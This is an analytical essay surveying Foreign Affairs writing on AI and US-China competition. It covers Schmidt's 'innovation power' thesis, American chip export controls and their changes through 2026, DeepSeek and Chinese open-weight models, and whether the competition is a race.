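# Foreign Affairs essays on AI, US-China competition and export controls

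## The magazine and Eric Schmidt's idea of innovation power

*Foreign Affairs* is an American magazine of international politics, published since 1922 by the Council on Foreign Relations, a membership organisation and think tank in New York. It runs long signed essays by academics, analysts and past or present officials. It comes out six times a year, a schedule that Foreign Affairs (2023) credits to James Hoge, its editor from 1992 to 2010. The founding editor, Archibald Cary Coolidge, wrote that the magazine "will tolerate wide differences of opinion" and would take responsibility only for giving its authors the chance to appear. The editors reprinted that statement at the front of Foreign Affairs' *Innovation Power* issue (2023). The magazine therefore has no official view of AI, though its authors come from a fairly small world. The Nation's *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise*, which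 is critical of the Council, describes the Council's fellows as designers of policy and its members as people from Wall Street, academia and elite journalism.

Several of the AI essays defend policies that their authors helped to make. Jake Sullivan, who championed controls on chip sales to China as President Joe Biden's national security adviser, wrote for the magazine in 2026. Ben Buchanan, who wrote for it in 2025, advised the same White House on AI. Former officials like these know what the government was trying to do, but they also have an obvious reason to conclude that it was right. Eric Schmidt has commercial interests as well. He was Google's chief executive and later its chairman. He then led the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president until 2021, and he now chairs the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that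 continues the commission's work. He also invests in AI companies and has founded a maker of military drones. Firms like his stand to gain if Washington spends more on AI and buys new weapons faster, as he urges. Google bought full-page advertisements in the issue that carried his essay. These interests are a reason to examine the evidence and reasoning behind each argument, though they do not make the arguments wrong.

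A few terms recur in all the essays. Compute is the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. An export control is a government rule that bans selling certain goods, software or services abroad, or requires a licence to do so. Frontier models need the most compute, and customs officers can stop shipments of chips but not downloads of published parameters.

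### The argument of "Innovation Power"

In September 2022 Schmidt and Yll Bajraktari, who runs the Special Competitive Studies Project, warned in the magazine that the United States could lose its technology contest with China. Schmidt's "Innovation Power", the cover essay of the March/April 2023 issue, presents a theory to accompany that warning.

Schmidt's essay begins with Ukraine. When Russia invaded in February 2022, its army was larger and better equipped, and few people expected Kyiv to hold. Schmidt attributes part of Ukraine's survival to technology. The government had moved its critical data to the cloud, citizens reported Russian units through a government phone app, and the Starlink satellites of the American company SpaceX kept the country connected. Schmidt grants that Ukrainian resolve, Russian weakness and Western support also mattered, but he doesn't try to separate their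 effects from that of technology. In the same issue of Foreign Affairs, the RAND analyst Dara Massicot explains much of the same outcome without reference to these technologies. She writes that President Vladimir Putin hid the plan from most senior leaders and from the troops until days or hours before the attack, so the army went in unprepared. The Ukrainian case therefore illustrates Schmidt's argument but is weak proof of it. It also illustrates something narrower than his title suggests, since Ukraine didn't invent the cloud or Starlink but was quick to adopt them.

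Schmidt defines innovation power as a country's ability to invent, adopt and adapt new technologies, and says it contributes to military strength, economic leverage and appeal abroad. He supports his claim that this ability now matters more than the older sources of power by contrasting AI with earlier technologies. Bronze, steel, steam and nuclear fission each had a threshold of mastery, and a country that crossed it drew level with those that had crossed it earlier. AI has no such threshold, he argues, because it helps produce further innovations, including better AI. Unlike a faster aeroplane, a faster computer helps engineers design its successor.

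The contrast is too sharp. Early steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and good steel went into the machine tools that shaped more steel. Economists have long called inventions that set off others in this way general-purpose technologies. But the difference in degree may still be large, which is all Schmidt's argument requires.

From this premise he derives a feedback loop in which AI speeds up research and research yields better AI. The source of a country's power then shifts from natural resources, or mastery of any one technology, to the capacity to keep innovating. The extreme case is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most mental work. In 2023 Schmidt thought AGI was years or perhaps decades away, and expected the first country to build it to gain a massive advantage, much like American nuclear superiority in the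 late 1940s.

Here the essay asserts more than it argues. For a lead to compound, the gains from the loop have to stay at home long enough to matter, and a developer who publishes an open-weight model gives a good part of them away. Research also has to be the slow step. If testing, building and selling take longer than discovery, then faster discovery mostly lengthens the queue. The nuclear comparison does Schmidt no favours either. The American monopoly lasted four years, and fission is one of his own examples of a technology in which latecomers draw level. (He makes a separate claim about military command at machine speed, which stands or falls on other evidence.)

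Schmidt thinks the United States leads for now, but that China is catching up in many fields and has passed it in some. He supports this field by field and gives no overall measure of innovation power, so "leads" is a judgement about which fields count most. According to a March 2023 summary by the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, Schmidt contrasts China's system, in which the state drives innovation and joins civilian to military work, with a looser American one that depends on government, industry and universities working together. Private companies have become the stronger partner in the American system since the end of the Cold War, and Schmidt argues that market forces alone will not keep the country's lead. He therefore wants federal investment in AI, semiconductors and renewable energy, among other fields, and immigration rules that let more talented foreigners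 in. He also wants the armed forces to adopt new technology faster and reorganise around it.

Those proposals depend mostly on the premise about market forces, which AI fits poorly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* puts federal spending on AI research outside defence at roughly $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, against more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. These figures confirm Schmidt's description of the private sector as the stronger party, but they hardly show that the market was failing to fund AI. His case is stronger for the things AI development relies on that companies cannot provide for themselves, such as visas, or that they had for decades been content to buy from Asia, such as chips.

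### Wang's objection

The most useful reply to Schmidt, Dan Wang's "China's Hidden Tech Revolution," appeared in the same issue. Wang, then a technology analyst who had spent years in China, argues that Chinese innovation has come from what firms learn in factories by producing in bulk, which he calls process knowledge. He compares making new technology to making an omelette, where a good recipe and a well-equipped kitchen are not enough for someone who has never cooked.

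Foreign companies, especially Apple's contractors, taught Chinese workers and managers to make complex devices in huge numbers, and those people took their skills to Chinese firms. Making an electric-car battery takes about a dozen steps, each of which depends on a near-perfect handover from the one before. Engineering managers who had learned to coordinate such steps in consumer electronics could do the same for batteries. Shenzhen, where the iPhone went into mass production in 2007, later led in consumer drones and virtual-reality headsets.

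Solar power is Wang's best case because American science led the field. Washington put tariffs on Chinese panels as early as 2012, but American manufacturers still could not compete. The advances of the following decade came mostly from cheaper production, where China was strong, and much less from scientific breakthroughs. Meanwhile, the United States had lost around five million manufacturing jobs since 2000, about a quarter of that workforce, along with the skills of machinists, managers and product designers. Wang thinks American companies took too literally the Taiwanese entrepreneur Stan Shih's observation that the profit in technology lies in design and marketing, with the least in manufacturing.

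Wang calls China's subsidies a fantastic waste and cites research which found that subsidized firms tend to have lower productivity growth. He credits the United States with a lead in chipmaking equipment and aircraft engines, which depend on combining several sciences, but doubts that it can ever match China in most high-volume manufacturing. He therefore advises the United States to give manufacturing the same standing as invention in the few strategic industries where it has a plausible advantage.

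The wording of Schmidt's definition covers a country that turns another country's solar cell into a cheap panel, since that country has adopted and adapted a technology. The argument behind the definition fits this case less well. Schmidt describes a feedback loop driven by discovery, in which better AI speeds up science, which leads to better AI. Process knowledge grows on the factory floor, only as fast as people and machines make goods, so a country can be very good at the loop while its factories decline. The definition also assigns no weights to invention, adoption and adaptation, so Schmidt's essay gives no way to decide whether the country that led the science or the one that took the industry had more innovation power in solar energy. A looser definition could count either as the winner, but the thesis that innovation power decides the contest would then be nearly circular.

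It is less clear how far Wang's point applies to AI. His evidence is about hardware, and he mentions AI only in passing, as one of the fields in which theft and protection do not explain China's rise. Language models are not made on assembly lines, but manufacturing does matter for data centres, power equipment and chips, which Schmidt later took up.

### Schmidt after 2023

Schmidt first moved his forecast for AGI closer. Earlier in 2025 he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that systems working at the level of the world's top scientists would probably arrive by the end of the decade, and he imagined them training themselves on data they generated. But in August 2025 he and Selina Xu, who researches China and AI in his office, wrote in a *New York Times* op-ed that it was uncertain how soon anyone could reach AGI. They argued that Silicon Valley's fixation on it was alienating the public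 and distracting the country from existing uses of AI. They also wrote that China cared much less about surpassing human intelligence and much more about putting existing systems to work, and that the United States risked falling behind China.

The political scientist Henry Farrell, who has also written for *Foreign Affairs*, compared the two pieces in *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, published in Programmable Mutter. Farrell argues that Schmidt had done more than anyone to form a new consensus in Washington. It held that competition with China matters above all else, that AGI is close, that whoever builds it first will probably win, and that control of advanced chips gives America the means to be first. Sullivan's case for chip controls belongs to that consensus. If AGI is not close, Farrell argues, there is much less justification for accepting the downsides of such a policy. He reads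 the op-ed as a sign that Schmidt was reaching the same conclusion.

In *How the U.S. Can Lead*, a *Time* article published four months after the August 2025 op-ed with Xu, Schmidt (2025) again described the stakes of AGI as immense and said that it could shift the global balance of power, though he now wrote of several overlapping contests where others saw one. His 2023 argument had emphasized "invent", while the op-ed emphasized "adopt". He could make this change without revising his definition of innovation power, which is convenient for him but also explains why the definition settles so little.

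In *The AI Grand Bargain* (November/December 2025), Buchanan and Tantum Collins, another former White House official, consider American strength in terms of production. Like Schmidt in 2023, they note how little the government has directed or paid for the scaling-up of AI, compared with nuclear power, space travel or the internet. Unlike him, they think this approach worked very well and is now reaching its limits. The bargain they propose is between AI companies, which need things only the government can arrange, above all electricity on a huge scale, and the government, which needs the companies' systems for national security. Their disagreement with "Innovation Power" is modest. Schmidt wanted the state to supply money and direction because the market would underinvest. Buchanan and Collins think the money is already there and the obstacles are power lines, permits and security, which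 a larger research budget alone would not address.

### Empires and the cost of the race

Schmidt wrote for the magazine again on 20 October 2026, with the historian Niall Ferguson and Lisa Klaassen, a doctoral candidate at the Oxford Internet Institute. Schmidt and Ferguson had discussed the AI competition with China five years earlier in *Schmidt Happens* (2021), a conversation recorded by the Hoover Institution. Ferguson's June working paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), described two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, both limited only by financial and physical constraints. The October essay is largely about those constraints.

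It argues that China and the United States have each assembled a new kind of empire. It uses the word fairly strictly, to mean a power that extends its authority over distant peoples without their explicit consent, with a centre that commands and a periphery that obeys. Infobae's *China, Estados Unidos y la carrera por un nuevo tipo de imperio* (2026) reports the argument that AI is imperial in two senses. First, both countries already had imperial traits, and AI extends their power. Second, AI is itself an imperial substance, as silver was for Habsburg Spain and oil for twentieth-century America, because whoever controls the frontier models gains leverage over science, production and culture everywhere else.

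The argument for that second sense, as set out in the Chinese translation, Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), is about scarcity. Empires have always rested on control of finite resources such as land, labour, food and metals. Software was an exception from the 1970s to the 2010s, since silicon was cheap and another copy of a program cost almost nothing. AI makes finite resources decisive again. Under the industry's scaling laws, which are regularities that researchers have found in experiments, a model improves as its developers add parameters, training data and compute. The frontier therefore depends on energy, critical minerals, advanced chips and vast amounts of capital, and a country below some minimum in energy, capital and compute cannot compete at all.

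In his 2023 essay, Schmidt wrote that power no longer came from natural resources but from the ability to keep innovating. Three years later, an essay he co-wrote compares AI to silver and oil. The two positions can be reconciled, because a feedback loop may need a great deal of electricity to run. But the comparison is still a large concession, and it brings Schmidt much closer to Wang.

Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt argue that scarcity creates dependence, because a handful of companies in two countries control frontier AI and everyone else uses it on their terms. Those users include governments that run public services on models they cannot inspect, and businesses built on an interface whose owner may reprice it or switch it off overnight. Britain ruled in a similar way, they argue, through coaling stations, straits, telegraph cables and sterling more than through the land it held. The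 parallel is good for chips and cloud services but poor for open-weight models, which cost as little to copy as the old software did and which no foreign company can switch off once a government has its own copy and the hardware to run it. The two countries also do not own every chokepoint, meaning every step in the supply chain where a few suppliers can cut off everyone else. For example, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

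America has the capital markets, the frontier laboratories and the best chips, but is held back by its power grid. China has state direction, manufacturing and plentiful cheap electricity, but lacks the most advanced chips. In 2017 Beijing published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and it set ministries, local governments and state banks to work on it. The American position grew instead out of private capital, light regulation and improvised export controls.

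What worries the authors is how empires end. Usually, they argue, the cost of holding on exhausts them before any rival breaks in. Their main example is Britain. The battleship *Dreadnought* of 1906 made the Royal Navy's existing fleet obsolete along with everyone else's, and so gave Germany a chance to catch up. British naval spending nearly doubled between 1900 and 1914, just as a Liberal government was taking on old-age pensions. After 1945 the debts of two world wars forced London to sell imperial assets while it built a welfare state. The translators' introduction on Huxiu condenses the lesson into a trilemma: a great power can probably manage two out of technological leadership, global commitments and generous welfare, but hardly all three. So the deciding question may be who can pay for the race, and not who reaches AGI first. (The same introduction objects to the word "empire" for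 China, as a Western and ideological label.)

The history supports the trilemma less strongly than the essay suggests. Before 1914 Britain paid for both the battleships and the pensions by raising taxes on high incomes and large estates, despite furious resistance from the House of Lords, and it still had more dreadnoughts than Germany when the war came. That looks like a political choice about taxation, and a government today could make a similar one. The years after 1945 are better evidence for the trilemma, but Britain then owed and needed dollars, which it could not issue.

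The economist Andrew Watt challenges this last point in a comment published the day after the essay. He argues that debt in a country's own currency calls for prudent policy but is not a crushing burden on the state that issues the currency. He applies this reasoning both to US debt, which is in dollars, and to the debts of China's local governments. He asks readers to separate finance from real resources, the old choice between guns and butter. The trilemma still applies to real resources, since engineers and turbines that go to data centres cannot go to hospitals or shipyards in the same year. But "who can pay" then depends less on the interest bill than on how quickly America can add electricity and how quickly China can make better chips. Watt thinks China has the better prospects on energy, and says that probably nobody can judge the AI side.

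## Export controls and compute as leverage over China

Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to try to stop Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips and from making their own. Most *Foreign Affairs* authors who write about the controls accept that they slow China down, but disagree about how long the delay lasts and whether it justifies the controls' downsides.

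### From chips to models

The restricted chips are mostly graphics processors, which carry out the many parallel multiplications involved in training a model. The American companies Nvidia and AMD lead in designing them, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures Nvidia's. The rules limit performance and don't name products, so Nvidia has designed weaker chips for China that stayed just under the limit at the time, first the H800 and later the H20.

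A ban on chips alone would only push China to make its own, so the controls also cover the machines that make them. According to ICLE, an American centre for law and economics, the controls are tightest on ASML's most advanced chip-printing machines, which use extreme-ultraviolet light. These machines need extremely precise light sources, mirrors and moving parts, and only a handful of chipmakers can afford one, so a newcomer would face decades of development for very few customers. The controls also limit Americans' freedom to service advanced Chinese factories. A provision called the foreign direct product rule extends the controls to goods made abroad with American technology or equipment, which lets Washington restrict what a Taiwanese factory sells to a Chinese customer.

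Allies had to agree too. Japan and the Netherlands struck a deal with Washington in January 2023, but according to War on the Rocks, the Japanese rules took effect that July and the Dutch ones only in January 2024. China kept legal access to older deep-ultraviolet machines. SMIC, its leading chipmaker, used them to make a 7-nanometre processor for Huawei, the telecoms company that is now China's main designer of AI chips. Older machines can print fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times, though this costs more and spoils more chips.

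A developer with less compute has to train a smaller model, use less data or wait longer, and it can run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, wrote in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that American firms control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms around 10 percent. He considers this a bigger advantage for the United States than its models.

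Training one frontier model takes only part of one large company's chips, so a tenth of the world's compute is enough for a few serious attempts. China's seven-to-one disadvantage is therefore better understood as a delay than as a sevenfold gap in model quality. Suppose effective compute at the frontier, meaning the quantity of chips multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, grows tenfold a year. A developer with a seventh of the leader's compute and equally good algorithms then reaches any given level about ten months after the leader (log 7 divided by log 10 is 0.85 of a year). With fourfold growth, the delay is about 17 months. These growth rates are only assumptions, but the example shows how controls of this kind can plausibly gain time for the leader.

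### Four years of changing rules

The first controls came in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT. A year later the government lowered the limits to cover the H800. In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

Nvidia's H20 chip shows how unsettled the policy had become. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, which amounted to a ban. In July the administration said it would grant the licences, and in August it arranged to take 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

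Trump went further on 8 December 2025, announcing that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes the rule that followed in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, had until then presumed that it would refuse licences for these exports. It would now judge each application separately, provided that American buyers had enough chips and a laboratory in the United States had tested the shipment. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) explains that the testing brought the chips into the United States, where a 25 percent tariff applied.

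Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad because BIS did not regard cloud computing as an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). A company could train a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia, for example, without importing any. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to let BIS regulate such remote access. BIS acted in November without waiting for the Senate, and said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it was bringing the rules on remote access into line with those on physical shipments.

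That rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China. An H200 rates a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H200s. Exporters also need licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is American-owned.

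### Sullivan's defence

Sullivan made the case for controls in *The Tech High Ground* (May/June 2026). He starts with China's strategy, which he describes as making the world dependent on China while making China independent of everyone else. For that, Beijing needs to control inputs that other economies cannot do without, rather than lead in every technology. It already controls processed rare earths, batteries and the precursor ingredients for many medicines.

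Sullivan's answer is for America to take and keep several areas of "high ground", or lasting structural advantages. One is military innovation. He also wants America to rebuild its capacity to make advanced technology, using price floors, loan guarantees and government purchasing to attract private money. He wants the rest of the world to run on American cloud services, chip designs and standards, and relations with Beijing to stay stable enough for the two governments to cooperate on shared dangers. Sullivan gives production far more weight than Schmidt did in 2023, and he makes an argument similar to Wang's that engineering know-how moves abroad when factories do.

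Export controls protect what this programme builds. Sullivan argues that advanced chips provide the computing power for a lasting lead in AI, and that AI speeds up progress in military power and almost every other field of science. Relaxing the controls would, in his view, surrender one of the most decisive advantages that America and its allies have. His rule of "small yard, high fence" means restricting a few technologies tightly and leaving ordinary trade alone. According to The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), the aim was to stay several generations ahead.

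The "small yard" of restricted technologies did not stay very small. Sullivan writes that his administration also restricted biotechnology equipment and American investment in Chinese quantum computing, and the Diffusion Rule would have extended chip controls to every country. That creates a problem for his digital high ground, because a Malaysian data centre operator that needs Washington's permission to buy from Nvidia has a reason to consider Huawei instead. Huawei is already exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt, as The Straits Times (2026) reports in *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*.

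Sullivan disputes the objection that controls have backfired by driving China to build its own chip industry. He replies that Chinese leaders had already made this a top national priority, and poured public money into it, before anyone contemplated the controls. He is right about the chronology, since Beijing set up its national chip fund in 2014 and made semiconductors part of its *Made in China 2025* plan the following year.

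### Whether controls build the rival industry

Sullivan's reply answers only part of the objection that Hanna Dohmen, Jacob Feldgoise and Charles Kupchan raised two years earlier. *The Limits of the China Chip Ban* (2024) accepts that Beijing was already investing in the industry, but argues that the ban gave Chinese suppliers new customers. While Chinese internet companies could buy from Nvidia, few had a reason to accept a worse domestic chip, and Chinese chipmakers preferred Dutch and Japanese tools for the same reason. The ban made them all turn to Chinese suppliers, which could then spend the revenue on research. A government's wish for self-sufficiency, even over a decade, may not be enough to create that demand.

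Dohmen and colleagues judge the controls separately by their two aims. They expect little effect on China's armed forces, since most weapons run on older chips that the rules don't cover, and the army can smuggle the few advanced ones it needs. They calculate that 3,500 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about 0.25 percent of expected shipments in 2024, could train a relatively advanced language model in 11 minutes. That figure is too low for a full training run. At full theoretical speed, those chips would perform around 2 × 10²¹ operations in 11 minutes, and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took roughly a hundred times as many, so a full run would take days. Their conclusion still holds, because an army can wait a few days, but the example doesn't apply to frontier models, which need far more computing power.

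They judge the policy more favorably on its economic aim, arguing that once Chinese stockpiles ran down, a shortage would slow the spread of AI through China's economy and give America a temporary edge. They want Washington to use that time to develop entirely new kinds of computing, such as machines that calculate with light. They think Washington has only limited power to obstruct a country of China's size.

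Nvidia draws a more commercial conclusion from the same worry. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports. The argument is that if Chinese developers keep building on American chips, Huawei loses its customers and America keeps its influence. Nvidia would earn billions from this policy, but the argument could still be sound. However, dependence gives a supplier leverage only if it might stop supplying, and a buyer who expects that will look for alternatives while still buying. Kahl adds that Chinese companies could use the chips to spread slightly less advanced but cheaper AI around the world and to build AI into machines and factories.

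### Retaliation and proliferation

Farrell objects that China can answer in kind. In "The Weaponized World Economy", a 2025 cover essay for *Foreign Affairs*, he and the political scientist Abraham Newman argue that America is no longer the only country with chokepoints. In passages that Farrell reproduces in Programmable Mutter, they cite a June 2025 speech in which Secretary of State Marco Rubio admitted that China had "cornered the market" for rare earths. By then, Washington was scaling back its own threats so that Beijing would not cripple parts of the American economy.

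The H20 fits this account well. When the administration allowed sales again in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the decision to a deal over rare-earth magnets. China's restrictions that spring mainly responded to Trump's tariffs, but a clearer example came in December 2024, before Trump returned to office. Beijing banned exports of gallium and germanium, both used in electronics, to the United States one day after Washington tightened its chip controls.

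Sullivan replies that Beijing was collecting such inputs anyway, and that America should find other suppliers for the most important ones. He concedes that full resilience is out of reach, but argues that each gap America closes deprives China of an important source of leverage. This is reasonable but leaves a timing problem, because a chip ban takes effect in a day and a new rare-earth industry takes years to build.

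Farrell sees the belief that AGI might be close as a motive for the chip controls, and that belief helps explain why officials accepted this risk. He cites interviews by the journalist Graham Webster in which former Biden administration officials said some of their colleagues had held this belief. Sullivan now writes that the contest has no end date, which makes it harder to justify giving up a lot for a head start.

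In a 2026 essay for the magazine, Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, describes an "AI trilemma" in which American policymakers have three conflicting goals: staying ahead of China, calming an anxious public and keeping innovation going. He explained what this means for chips in a June interview, which the Council published as *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"*. He rejects Nvidia's argument and says he is happy for America to be stronger than China. But he thinks Washington attends only to the danger of a war between the superpowers and overlooks a separate danger, the spread of dangerous AI to criminals, terrorists and rogue states.

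For the first, he suggests, a somewhat stronger China might even help. Nuclear parity deterred both sides in the Cold War, and the United States, the only country to have used atomic bombs in war, did so while it had a monopoly on them. This is weak support, because the United States kept that monopoly for four more years without using another bomb in war. Nuclear deterrence also depends on each side being sure that it could strike back after an attack, and nobody has shown that this would be true of AI.

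Mallaby's argument about proliferation is much better. In 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to carry out cyberattacks that he thinks could destabilise the whole internet. He puts Chinese developers about eight months behind and expects them to publish an equally capable model with open weights. A company that runs its own model can cut off an attacker, as Anthropic and OpenAI did after hackers used their systems against targets in Mexico, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. He would therefore lift some chip restrictions if China agreed to a joint non-proliferation regime like the nuclear one.

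A defender of controls can reply that if the dangerous open-weight model is going to come from China, slowing Chinese developers postpones the danger and selling them chips brings it closer. The trade makes sense only if Beijing would keep its side of the deal. Mallaby reports that former Biden officials doubt it would, and answers that Washington built the nuclear regime while dealing with Nikita Khrushchev. He doesn't say how anyone would verify that a model file had not leaked, which is harder than inspecting a reactor. Still, a delay achieves little unless somebody uses it to prepare, and Sullivan's essay calls for common tests of AI systems before release but doesn't discuss open-weight models.

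### DeepSeek as a test

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. In mathematics and programming, R1 came close to the best American model of that kind then on sale. According to the Republic of Agora (2025), a site that reposts policy papers, the Nasdaq index fell 3.1 percent in one day because financial analysts had not thought a Chinese firm could build such a model.

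R1 showed that clever engineering can replace a good deal of hardware. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, took 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or about two months. At a rental price of two dollars per chip-hour, that comes to $5.6 million, the figure that alarmed investors. It leaves out salaries, earlier research and failed experiments, but it was still very low. Much of the saving came from a design that uses only about one in eighteen of the model's parameters to process each word.

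R1 was weaker evidence about the export controls than the headlines suggested. DeepSeek used H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the October 2022 rules and could legally sell to Chinese companies until the rules changed a year later. R1 therefore exposed a gap in the first version of the policy, but could not show whether the later version worked. Outsiders also didn't know how many other chips DeepSeek had. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Because DeepSeek published its methods, American laboratories could use them too, on many more chips.

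Dohmen and her co-authors anticipated R1 fairly well. Six months before its release, they wrote that smaller models needing less computing power could help China keep pace. Kahl names DeepSeek first among the Chinese firms that are catching up and thinks the gap is already marginal for drafting text or writing routine code, yet he still regards compute as America's main advantage. The two views are compatible if compute now matters less for building one good model than for serving it to millions of people. Mallaby worries most about the open weights and imagines a crisis in which Washington learns that DeepSeek is about to publish a model as capable as Mythos. Sullivan's defence of chip controls, written sixteen months after R1, strangely doesn't mention DeepSeek.

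### The evidence of 2026

The first licensed H200s reached China in late August 2026, more than eight months after Trump's announcement (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then said in November that it had stopped shipping them. It gave no reason, but Beijing had restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne (2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while some 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting approval. At around $30,000 a chip, the $2.4 billion would cover about 80,000 chips, which is consistent with the deliveries but excludes nearly all of those in Hong Kong.

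This counts against Nvidia's theory, since the United States offered chips that would have kept China dependent and China declined most of them. It also gives Sullivan some support, because Beijing evidently wants its own industry badly enough to hold back chips that its companies are short of. But the controls may still have contributed to China's refusal, since four years of bans and reversals had given Beijing good reason to distrust an American supplier.

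Smuggling is much harder to measure. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that investigators' main suspect is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers and may have diverted Nvidia chips to China. Huang resigned in November amid scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who once led Megaspeed, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November. If the suspicions are correct, they confirm the 2024 warning about leaks, but a suspected case doesn't show how many chips reached China. Kahl's ten percent figure for China is therefore rough and may leave out rented chips altogether.

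Huawei and a smaller designer, Cambricon, are on course to dominate China's market for AI servers as Nvidia retreats, Deng (2026) reported in June in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*. Dohmen and her co-authors predicted this shift in demand, but supply has not kept up. In September Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months, but it also admitted that it could not make enough chips, Peddie (2026) notes in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*. The 960 goes on sale in 2027 and will still trail Nvidia's best chips. One obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. No Chinese maker yet produces it in volume, according to Downing (2026) in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, and Huawei doesn't say who makes the memory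 it uses. A large share of the market is only a modest gain while chips are short, and the window that looked temporary in 2024 is still open.

The gap between American and Chinese models is much narrower than the gap in chips. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that even sceptics rated "pretty much on par" with the best public models of early 2026, according to ICLE's *Open Models, Closed Minds*. That puts it roughly half a year behind, slightly less than the eight months Mallaby gives. The true gap may be larger, because American companies don't release everything they have. For quite a long time, for example, almost nobody outside Anthropic could use Mythos.

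It is also unclear how Moonshot got so close. Critics accuse it of building Kimi on stolen American material. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* describes a joint letter in which Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and more than 20 other companies reject that charge and defend distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, as something every major laboratory does. If Moonshot relied heavily on distillation, K3 is better evidence of how fast a follower can copy than of how well anyone can innovate with few chips. The danger that worries Mallaby is the same either way, because K3's weights are public. About six months after the best American models of early 2026 came out, anyone with enough hardware could run something close to them, and no company could switch it off.

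## Whether AI competition is a race

A six-month lead over China could be worth almost everything or very little, depending on whether the two countries are in a race. Many American officials are sure they are. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this" (quoted in Elgan 2026, *Let's compete with China on AI social impact*). Most of the *Foreign Affairs* writers who have discussed the race framing since 2025 reject it, though they object to different parts of it.

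"Race" is the exact word for AI competition only if both countries are pursuing the same goal, the first to reach it wins a prize that the other doesn't get, and the winner's lead lasts. Companies looking for the same drug are in a race in this sense, unlike competing bakers, because the law gives the first to patent it about twenty years without competitors.

### The case for a race

Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, opens *America Can Win the AI Race* (2023) with the Industrial Revolution. In 1790 Europe, China and India held roughly equal shares of world manufacturing. By 1900 Europe had 62 percent, China 6 percent and India less than 2 percent. Europeans turned this economic strength into military power, and by 1914 they occupied or controlled more than 80 percent of the world's land. Scharre treats AI as another technology that can decide which countries dominate.

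His figures show how large the gains can be, but not that they go to whoever is first. Britain industrialised decades before Germany, yet Germany was making more steel by the 1890s, and the United States overtook both. China and India fell so far behind because they had little modern industry for most of a century, whereas nobody expects China to go without AI.

The argument that being first matters depends on AI improving itself. Mallaby, who rejects the argument, explained it in his June interview. Once a model can write all the code for its successor, and that successor can do the same for the next, capability climbs almost vertically and nobody can catch up. This is Schmidt's feedback loop with the human researchers removed. If it works as described, the finish line is the point at which AI takes over its own development, and whoever gets there first wins an enormous prize and a permanent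 lead.

But faster progress does not by itself lengthen a lead. Suppose China reaches every level of capability eight months after America. If capability doubles every year, America is always about 1.6 times ahead. If automated AI research shortens the doubling time to two months, China is still eight months behind, but America is now 16 times ahead. Capability has no agreed unit, so this is only an illustration. Self-improvement can therefore make a short lead far more valuable without making it permanent. The lead would be permanent only if the follower could not start the same process, or if the leader stopped the follower from doing so. The law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson (2026) write in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that stopping China would involve conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation.

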